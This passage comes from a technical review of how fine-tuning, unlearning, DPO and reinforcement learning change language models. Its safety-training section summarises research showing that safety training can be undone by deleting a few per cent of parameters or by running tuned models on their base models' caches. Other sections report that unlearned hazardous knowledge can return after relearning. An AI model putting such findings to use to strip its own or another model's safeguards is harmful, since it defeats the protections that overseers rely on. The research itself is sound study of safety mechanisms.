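| Lower | Forget set | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Lower | Retain set | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Higher | Forget set | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Higher | Retain set | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

At the lower rate, the model seemed ruined but recovered completely after retraining on the forget set. This retraining could have retaught the forget set, but it could not so easily have retaught the retain set, which also recovered. At the higher rate, the loss was permanent, which is consistent with the rewriting account, but the model lost everything else too.

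Xu and colleagues also report a "seemingly irreversible" case of selective forgetting, produced by a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent and rose only to 31.5 after retraining on unrelated data. Accuracy on the retain set fell by 14 points and recovered by 2. But in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance, and here they used none of it. Retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others would be a fairer test.

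A similar reservation applies to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) and its method, JensUn++. Three models unlearned four topics in succession, and the paper reports that the knowledge did not return, even when the questions were indirect or reversed. Its relearning test used only data from the retain set. This improves on earlier methods' results against harmless data, but a method can pass the test and still leave knowledge that training on closely related text would recover. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does include a model retrained without the forgotten data. Its method, DareU, slowed relearning more than several older methods did, but the retrained model relearned even more slowly.

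Lee and colleagues come closest to showing deletion with a method called UNDO, which starts from the suppressed model's own weights. It first damages all of them:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the amount of noise, and α sets how far the weights move from their old values. UNDO then trains the damaged model to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but repairing the model took more computation. For Korean the trade-off was roughly linear, which suggests knowledge can disappear from a network by degrees. At the strongest settings, the small language and arithmetic models resisted relearning as well as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

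That took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch, so it is hardly fine-tuning in the sense of the wrapper claim. A much lighter version of UNDO, applied to Google's pretrained Gemma-2-2B, slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered general test scores by about 5 per cent. Some rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair stage was too short, because it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

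## Is the change small and confined to one place?

A wrapper sounds like something thin, so evidence that fine-tuning changes very little in a network can look like evidence for the wrapper account. But a change can be thin in at least four ways:

- Training changes few of the weights.
- The change is small in size, or has a low rank, which means that it can push a layer's output in only a few independent directions.
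- Only a few layers, or a few positions in the text, matter to the new behaviour.
- The change in function is simple, like adding 1 to a count.

Jain and colleagues' wide sense of "wrapper" requires only a simple change in function. Their narrow sense also requires that a few components carry out that change. Neither sense specifies how many weights have to change, or by how much.

### Why one kind of thinness does not imply another

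Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights. The table compares three changes to the layer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight.

| Change | Share of weights changed | Size | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to the 1,000 weights that link each input to the output with the same number | 0.1% | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| Add 0.001 to every weight | 100% | 1 | 1 |
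| Add 1 to a single weight | 0.0001% | 1 | 1 |

The change to 1,000 weights affects only a small fraction of the matrix's weights but has the highest possible rank. Adding 0.001 to every weight has the lowest rank, because all the outputs change by the same amount, 0.001 times the sum of the inputs.

None of these figures measures how simple the change in function is. Suppose a network outputs u × (number of a's) + w × (number of b's), and pretraining has set u to 1 and w to 0. Fine-tuning can make it count b's instead by changing just two weights, u to 0 and w to 1. This is selection, and the new answer can't be computed from the old one, because a string with 7 a's can have any number of b's. Conversely, adding 1 to a count is a very simple function, but a network could spread it over 1,000 weights that each contribute 0.001.

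A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so a change to all its layers may still have most of its effect at one token.

### Few weights

Researchers were looking for small, task-specific parts of language models before the current debate. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier example, a 2023 paper by Panigrahi and colleagues on "skill localization". Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after a stage of training and counted the weights that had stayed the same to within 0.00001. After reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

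The changes were small only in this respect. They reached almost every layer and weight matrix, and their rank was above 99 per cent of the maximum in the four models for which the paper reports it.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training of two models from the same starting points, but updated only the weights that had changed in the original runs. Both models did at least as well on average as the fully trained versions, and more than 90 per cent of their weights ended up with the same values. Updating the other weights was evidently unnecessary, although it had taken a complete training run to identify them.

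The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with only about 7 per cent for DPO on text unlike the model's own. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns a high probability.

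#### The effect of rounding

Some of this sparsity comes from how the weights are stored. Most of these models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), the format cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

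Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the stored values stayed the same from one step to the next. A weight that looks untouched may therefore have had a non-zero gradient throughout training. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity disappears when all of training uses 32-bit numbers. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, which probably explains part of the difference between the two.

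Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, had already argued that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but cannot fully explain it. They replaced the fixed tolerance with one proportional to each weight and found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Common training software keeps its running totals in 32-bit numbers, so tiny updates can add up over thousands of steps. If a stored weight is unchanged at the end of training, its updates must have cancelled out or remained small in total.

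Zhu and colleagues also compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the weights that two runs had both changed made up about 58 per cent of those that either had changed, compared with about 43 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model influences which weights change. Rounding could also produce some of this overlap, because small weights register smaller changes than large ones do and would tend to show up as changed in every run.

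The overlap doesn't mean that the runs learned the same thing, because two runs can change the same weights by different amounts. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the directions of the updates and concludes that models trained with reinforcement learning take different shortcuts, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves models in shared directions. The paper also shows that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues.

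Rounding may also explain the high rank. If a rank-one change adds a little to every weight, and rounding then cancels the addition at irregularly scattered weights, the remaining change usually has a much higher rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that low-rank adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning even at rank one. The high rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured is therefore not evidence that the tasks needed a complicated change.

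#### Choosing the weights in advance

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, tried to predict which weights training would need. For each weight θᵢ, they calculated how sensitive the model's own answers are to it:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²,

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the average covers answers that the model itself generates. They proved that the expected gradient gᵢ of the weight satisfies

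|gᵢ| ≤ s√Fᵢ.

The factor s depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, for example, it reflects how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt. As long as s is moderate, a weight with a small Fᵢ gets a small gradient, whatever the model is being trained to do.

Many weights have a small Fᵢ because they affect all the likely next words in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "She drank a cup of", which could continue with "tea" or "coffee". A change that favours liquids in general raises the scores of both words, so it hardly affects the choice between them.

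To test the idea, they calculated Fᵢ for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the highest Fᵢ on mathematics. This produced 85 per cent of the improvement from full training. Training 5 per cent of the weights produced 99 per cent, and training random sets of the same size did much worse.

A small set of weights can therefore be enough, at least for this model and task. But 0.1 per cent of the model is still about 1.7 million weights, which could implement a complicated function. The measure also shows only which weights strongly affect the output, not what training does with them.

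### How DPO reduces toxicity

Researchers have looked inside models more closely in a dispute about how DPO makes them less toxic. The dispute concerns the neurons in a transformer's MLPs. Each neuron has input weights k, with which it reads the residual stream x, and output weights v, with which it writes to it. The MLP adds

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = σ(x·kᵢ),

to the residual stream. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. In GPT-2, an overlap x·k of 2 gives an activation of about 1.95, and an overlap of −1 gives about −0.16.

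Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe on GPT-2 medium to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They looked for neurons whose output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some that made insults and swear words more likely. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which cut its toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

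The toxic neurons' weights had barely changed, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the toxic neurons had become less active, because small changes throughout the network had shifted the residual stream away from their input weights. Lee and colleagues call this shift an "offset" that bypasses the toxic neurons. When they made those neurons easier to activate, the toxic outputs returned.

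In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the improvement the toxic neurons could explain in GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. They also did the same with every neuron that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores.

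| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All neurons that pushed less towards toxicity patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24 per cent of the effect of DPO in GPT-2 ((0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210)) and about 3 per cent in Llama and Gemma.

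The rest came from slight shifts across the whole network. Between 52 and 58 per cent of the neurons came to push less towards toxicity and the others came to push more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues divide the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Together the groups include every neuron that reduced toxicity, so the last column of the table is better evidence that the effect is widespread than that these four groups have special roles. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted towards toxicity.

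#### Do the two studies conflict?

Both teams agree that DPO hardly changes the weights and that the toxic neurons survive, but they disagree about whether the lower activity of those neurons is the main reason toxicity falls. Lee and colleagues found that subtracting one toxic neuron's output weights, suitably scaled, from the last layer reduced toxicity by about 60 per cent as much as DPO did. This shows that the direction of those weights matters, but DPO might reduce toxicity along the same direction by other means. Yang and colleagues used patching to test the lower-activity explanation more directly, and even in GPT-2, which both teams studied, they attributed three-quarters of the effect to other neurons.

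DPO therefore makes a small change spread over most of the network, but the change may still be simple in function. Yang and colleagues imitated it without any training by raising or lowering the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent, depending on whether each neuron's output weights pointed towards or away from toxicity. In Llama this lowered the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, although the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals somewhat less well. The imitation only shifts the model's activations in a fixed direction, as did the addition that made Gupta and colleagues' base model give in.

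These findings fit both the wrapper and selection accounts. An offset that keeps existing neurons from activating is selection. A general push away from toxicity, added to whatever the model would otherwise write, is closer to a wrapper. Yang and colleagues suspect that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring the toxic text back, because the protection is spread so thinly.

### Which layers change

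If fine-tuning adds a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' narrow sense, the later layers should change most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked for this pattern in Mistral-7B and in OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the similarity between the activations of base and tuned models on a scale where 1 means the same structure. In the largest model, the similarity stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the end.

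Part of this decline would occur even if every layer changed equally, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the differences accumulate. The contrast between early and late layers is smaller in the weights themselves. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model, the early layers' attention weights also changed, by about 0.05 per layer, and the change rose to just over 0.10 in the last.

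The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal segments and placed low-rank adapters in only some of them, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adapters in one of the three middle segments gave 37.5 per cent accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 28 per cent for adapters in all layers. In the smallest model, training only the last segment gave 13.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all layers. Changing only the layers near the output was apparently not enough to learn this task well.

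The advantage of the middle layers is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The best combination of segments differed from model to model, and picking the best one after seeing the scores favours combinations that did well by chance. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between base and tuned models. In their example from a test of general knowledge, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the score by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to show where an ability is located. But Gupta and colleagues' attention swaps had much larger effects and also pointed to middle layers.

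### Which positions carry the new behaviour

A language model reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which is the content they retrieve. The model stores these keys and values in a cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache.

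Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used the cache to separate prompt processing from answer generation. They ran the prompt through a fine-tuned model, then gave the resulting cache to the original model, which generated the answer with its own weights. If the answer shows the new behaviour, the change in prompt processing is enough to produce it. They also did the reverse, giving the original model's cache to the fine-tuned model.

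The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, using low-rank adapters in all layers. Some tasks taught a convention, some a disposition and others a capability.

| Type of task | Examples | Original model with the tuned model's cache | Tuned model with the original model's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Always answering in German; refusing harmless requests | Mostly shows the new behaviour | Mostly loses it |
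| Dispositions | Endorsing false claims; giving malicious answers after training on bad medical advice | Shows it to a large extent if the cache covers the whole prompt or the answer as well | Mostly loses it, though endorsing false claims often persists until the swap covers more of the cache |
| Capabilities | Extracting records in a fixed format; turning Hungarian spelling into phonetic symbols | Mostly does not show it | Mostly keeps it |

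For example, one Qwen model gave malicious answers 7.2 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice. The original model never did so with its own cache, but did so 4.8 per cent of the time when it used the tuned model's cache throughout. There were exceptions, such as the same model's habit of writing without capital letters, which transferred only about half the time.

#### A few influential tokens

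Loos and Eberle then swapped the cache one token at a time. After the first k tokens, they measured how close the model's predictions had come to those of the tuned model:

s(k) = D_original / (D_original + D_tuned).

Each D measures how far the predictions are from those of the model named, so s runs from 0 (identical to the original model) to 1 (identical to the tuned model). The score jumped at a few tokens, mostly in the standard system prompt and in the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. The user's own words usually changed it little.

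These tokens were the same in every training example, so the models may have learned to store the new behaviour there. Low-rank adapters changed the weights in every layer, but for conventions and dispositions, much of the effect passed through a few token positions.

#### What a transfer proves

When the original model answers in German from the tuned model's cache, its own weights generate the German, so a wrapper that the tuned model applies only while writing the answer cannot explain the result. Loos and Eberle compare the tuned cache to a learned steering signal that activates behaviour the original model can already express, and they note that an explicit instruction in the prompt can produce all the conventions they tested. These results support the view that fine-tuning selects behaviour the model is already capable of.

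The failure of capabilities to transfer is harder to interpret. A newly built mechanism that has to run at each output token would not transfer, but neither would a simple wrapper. If a tuned counting model adds 1 only when it writes the answer, its cache contains the old count, and the original model will give the old answer. So the experiment can show that fine-tuning changed how a model writes, but not how large or new the change is. It also doesn't prove that a cache cannot hold a capability, since Loos and Eberle cite other work in which specially trained caches improved reasoning as much as fine-tuning did.

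#### The effect of the training method

How much a tuned model depends on its own cache varies with the learning rate. Loos and Eberle tested this mainly with the habit of answering in German. With low-rank adapters and a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, the tuned Qwen model stopped answering in German when it used the original model's cache. At a rate of 0.0001, 64 per cent of its answers were still in German, and at 0.0002, 86 per cent were.

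Full fine-tuning behaved like adapter training at about eight times the learning rate. At the highest rates, transfer from the tuned cache to the original model also weakened. One set of fully tuned models answered in German almost every time, but when the original model used their cache, it answered in German only 21 per cent of the time. Stronger training had apparently moved most of the behaviour into the writing stage. For the capabilities, higher rates made little difference. Even at ten times the usual rate, the original model extracted no records correctly with the tuned cache.

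A new behaviour can therefore be confined to a few positions in the answer after gentle training but appear throughout it after stronger training. Results from one training method are weak evidence about another, even if the two models behave identically.

### What safety training changes

Safety training also appears shallow, though studies use the word in different senses. Yang and colleagues cite several 2024 works for this view, including *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by Jain, Lubana and colleagues. In another of these works, Qi and colleagues found that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. If so, little may stop a model that has already begun to comply with a harmful request.

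Wei and colleagues undid safety training by deleting a selected 3 per cent of a model's parameters. This resembles the pruning of a few neurons in counting models. But safety training may have changed other parameters too, since a widely spread mechanism may still depend on a few critical parts. Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also weaken safety training.

Other evidence concerns token positions. Loos and Eberle cite studies that trace safety decisions to the markers around the user's message, the same kind of token that mattered in their own experiments. They also cite 2026 work by Lin and colleagues, who ran instruction-tuned models on the caches of their base versions. Most of these models became more harmful, which suggests that their safety training depended on how they processed the prompt.

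This probably isn't true of all safety training. When Loos and Eberle trained a model to refuse even harmless requests at their usual learning rate, the refusals mostly disappeared once it used the original model's cache. When they trained it at ten times that rate, it still refused every time, even with the original cache.

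## Can fine-tuning create an ability the base model lacked?

Fine-tuning can give a small network an ability it lacked. Boursier and Flammarion proved that it can recover a feature that pretraining missed. It is harder to show that a language model lacked an ability before fine-tuning, because a base model that fails a test may succeed once in fifty attempts or may need a different prompt. For example, the base models in Gupta and colleagues' study could barely answer in chat format.

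The main dispute is over reinforcement learning for reasoning, usually on mathematics or programming problems that can be checked automatically. The model trains only on its own attempts, so it never sees a solution that it couldn't have produced. If it can then solve problems it couldn't solve before, training must have added to its abilities.

### Counting rare successes

Researchers allow for rare successes by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

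pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of its attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts (its pass@256), because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98²⁵⁶, or 0.6 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 28% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
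| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

A score of zero doesn't prove that the ability is absent. If a model fails all 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For 1,024 failures the limit is 0.3 per cent. More attempts lower the limit but never bring it to zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Anyone who claims that a base model cannot do something should therefore state how many attempts it was given.

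Which of two models has the higher average pass@k over many problems can change as k grows. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10 per cent of the time, and a trained version solves six of them every time and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, the trained version averages 60 per cent and the base model 10 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained version still solves six.

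### Base models at large k

Yue and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems when given 128 attempts at each. Programming tasks and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results. When the researchers trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

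The selection account predicts this pattern, because training makes some of the model's existing solutions much more likely and others less likely. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning ability comes from the base model and cannot exceed the base model's own.

Lucky guesses could be inflating the base models' scores. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition used in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1 per cent of the time, and 256 guesses per problem (k = 256) would solve 23 per cent of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model could solve. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, it had one for 24 of 25. The trained models did slightly worse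 on both (4 of 6 and 23 of 25). Guessing also doesn't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is weaker. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model, for 16 answers from the trained model to each of two AIME problems. These answers were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical ones. But perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can be low even when the answer depends on a step the base model almost never takes. For example, if one decisive step in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it raises the perplexity by only 0.7 per cent compared with a step that was certain, but makes the whole solution a thousand times rarer.

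Yue and colleagues also tested a model distilled from a stronger one by training on its written solutions. The distilled model beat its base model at every k. This kind of fine-tuning can evidently extend what a model solves in a realistic number of attempts, so their conclusion about reinforcement learning doesn't hold for fine-tuning in general.

### Gains that a falling average can hide

Training might teach a model to solve some new problems but make it lose a larger number, so that pass@k falls even though the model has learned something. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning inherently does this. They trained with eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5 per cent, and pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More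 training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 noticeably, but it keeps narrowing the range of the model's answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly attributes much of the damage to problems that the base model can solve but usually gets wrong.

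Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. A few of these changes would happen by chance. If a model has a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even without training.

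In another experiment, which doesn't depend on results for individual problems, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve. It is weaker evidence of a new mechanism, because a group of eight failures contains no correct answer to reinforce. The training could only make wrong answers less likely, which shifted probability to other answers the model could already give.

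A further objection is that the training runs may have been too short, since Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer runs would take a model beyond its base model's abilities. In 2025 Liu and colleagues reported on ProRL, a recipe with more training steps, periodic resets of the reference model and a broad mix of tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but reached a plateau on others. The survey adds that conflicting results often come from differences in how well the base model already suited the task.

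*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, after testing a shorter training run, a development team cancelled a longer one to save the expense. At k = 64, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model missed. But ten problems are too few to rule out a modest gain. A recipe that made a fifth of such problems solvable would still produce no solutions in a sample of ten about 11 per cent of the time. The report also acknowledges that the team never tried ProRL's recipe.

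### Models that use tools

Repeated attempts may substitute less well for skill when later steps in a task depend on earlier ones. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The model has to find out who the director is before it can look up the nationality, so if it can search only once per attempt, no number of fresh attempts will help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool, then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five searches per attempt.

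| Type of problem (100 each) | Solved by the original model | Solved after reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search or training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what a model can do when a task requires information to be gathered in sequence. That conclusion rests on only five gains and one loss, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Independent searches benefited just as much. Pooling them with the sequential ones gives ten gains and two losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time, but the pooled result is about searching in general. Supervised fine-tuning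 on the same 200 questions reduced the number of sequential problems solved from 77 to 73, so practice with the questions does not by itself explain the improvement. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis of the mechanism supports selection more, because training shifted the model towards those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, and mainly improved how it used what it found.

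*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search model. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best result in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. But 16 attempts are too few to tell a new ability from a more reliable one. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raised the rate to 35 per cent, the chance of solving it in two attempts would be 58 per cent, so the same result could appear even if the base model could already solve every problem.

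### Steering the base model

Researchers can try to make the base model succeed by intervening in its activations, instead of waiting for it to succeed on its own. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this with nine pairs of models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Each pair was a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it to reason at length before answering.

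They first used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then generated the solution while the thinking model ran alongside it. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add.

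The measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that steering closes:

R = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking-model accuracy − base accuracy).

R averaged 76 per cent across three mathematics benchmarks for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, with steering on only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For the five models trained wholly or partly on demonstrations, it averaged 11 per cent. Steering with random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse, and choosing the category at random reduced R to 20 to 28 per cent.

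The 32-billion-parameter models give the fairest comparison, because reinforcement learning and distillation brought them to about the same accuracy. On the MATH500 benchmark, steering raised the base model from 61.1 to 81.8 per cent when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, and from 61.0 to 66.4 per cent when it was trained by distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation also changes the steps. The smaller gain for distillation is consistent with Loos and Eberle's finding that capabilities learned from example answers mostly do not transfer through the cache. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that poorly fitted steering vectors could also explain it.

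The high score has two weaknesses. First, the steering vectors were trained on the thinking model's next tokens, and the thinking model was needed throughout to detect where the base model was going wrong. Some of the thinking model's ability may therefore have reached the base model through these signals, although a handful of vectors could hardly contain the answers themselves. Second, on the two harder benchmarks, steering closed only 49 to 60 per cent of the gap for the two largest models trained with reinforcement learning. The rest of the gap may be due to better timing that the method failed to capture, or to something the base models lacked.

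### Choosing between strategies a model has learned

A researcher who first teaches a model its strategies knows which ones were available to it. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic on a cycle of 11 numbers with scrambled symbols, so that a model could not rely directly on ordinary sums. Evaluation problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. The model can work forwards through the operations, which suits evaluation, or backwards from the end, which suits inversion.

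They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, using problems of two to five steps. They then trained the copies further with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on new problems of this length.

| Solutions shown in tuning | Evaluation, before and after reinforcement learning (%) | Inversion, before and after reinforcement learning (%) |
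|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both, at random | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The model that had seen both kinds learned within about 40 training steps to use each where it worked. The models that had seen only one kind never found the other, though it would have helped them a great deal. Reinforcement learning made the backward strategy far more reliable on long problems, but only when training included long problems. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so they do not show what models would find with longer training.

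### Combining known skills

Even if reinforcement learning teaches a model no new steps, it might teach the model to combine steps it already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with artificial functions that rearrange strings of text. They taught a model to compute the output of single functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen in training, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's individual operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

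Reinforcement learning on only the single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Yuan and colleagues think much of the earlier pessimism came from this and from benchmarks on which the base model already had a good pass@k, and so had little to gain. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same failure in mathematics. The models it tested often scored above 69 per cent on each of two skills after training on them separately, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both.

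Training on combined problems works better than training without them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4 per cent accuracy on three-part problems after reinforcement learning that included two-part problems, compared with 40.3 per cent after training without them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks helps with the individual skills more than practice on the individual skills helps with combined tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, the models could handle more numbers and arrange the operations in patterns new to them, but they remained weak on some lopsided arrangements.

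Krishnamurthy and colleagues disagree with Yuan and colleagues about the starting conditions that reinforcement learning needs. In the Krishnamurthy study, the model could solve each part of a problem, but reinforcement learning improved its results on problems with three to five parts only if its earlier tuning had included two-part examples. The findings may differ because of how often the models succeeded at the outset. Yuan and colleagues trained on simple combinations, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started at three parts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. A model that makes eight attempts with a success rate of 0.1 per cent will fail all eight more than 99 per cent of the time.

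### An experiment with known pretraining

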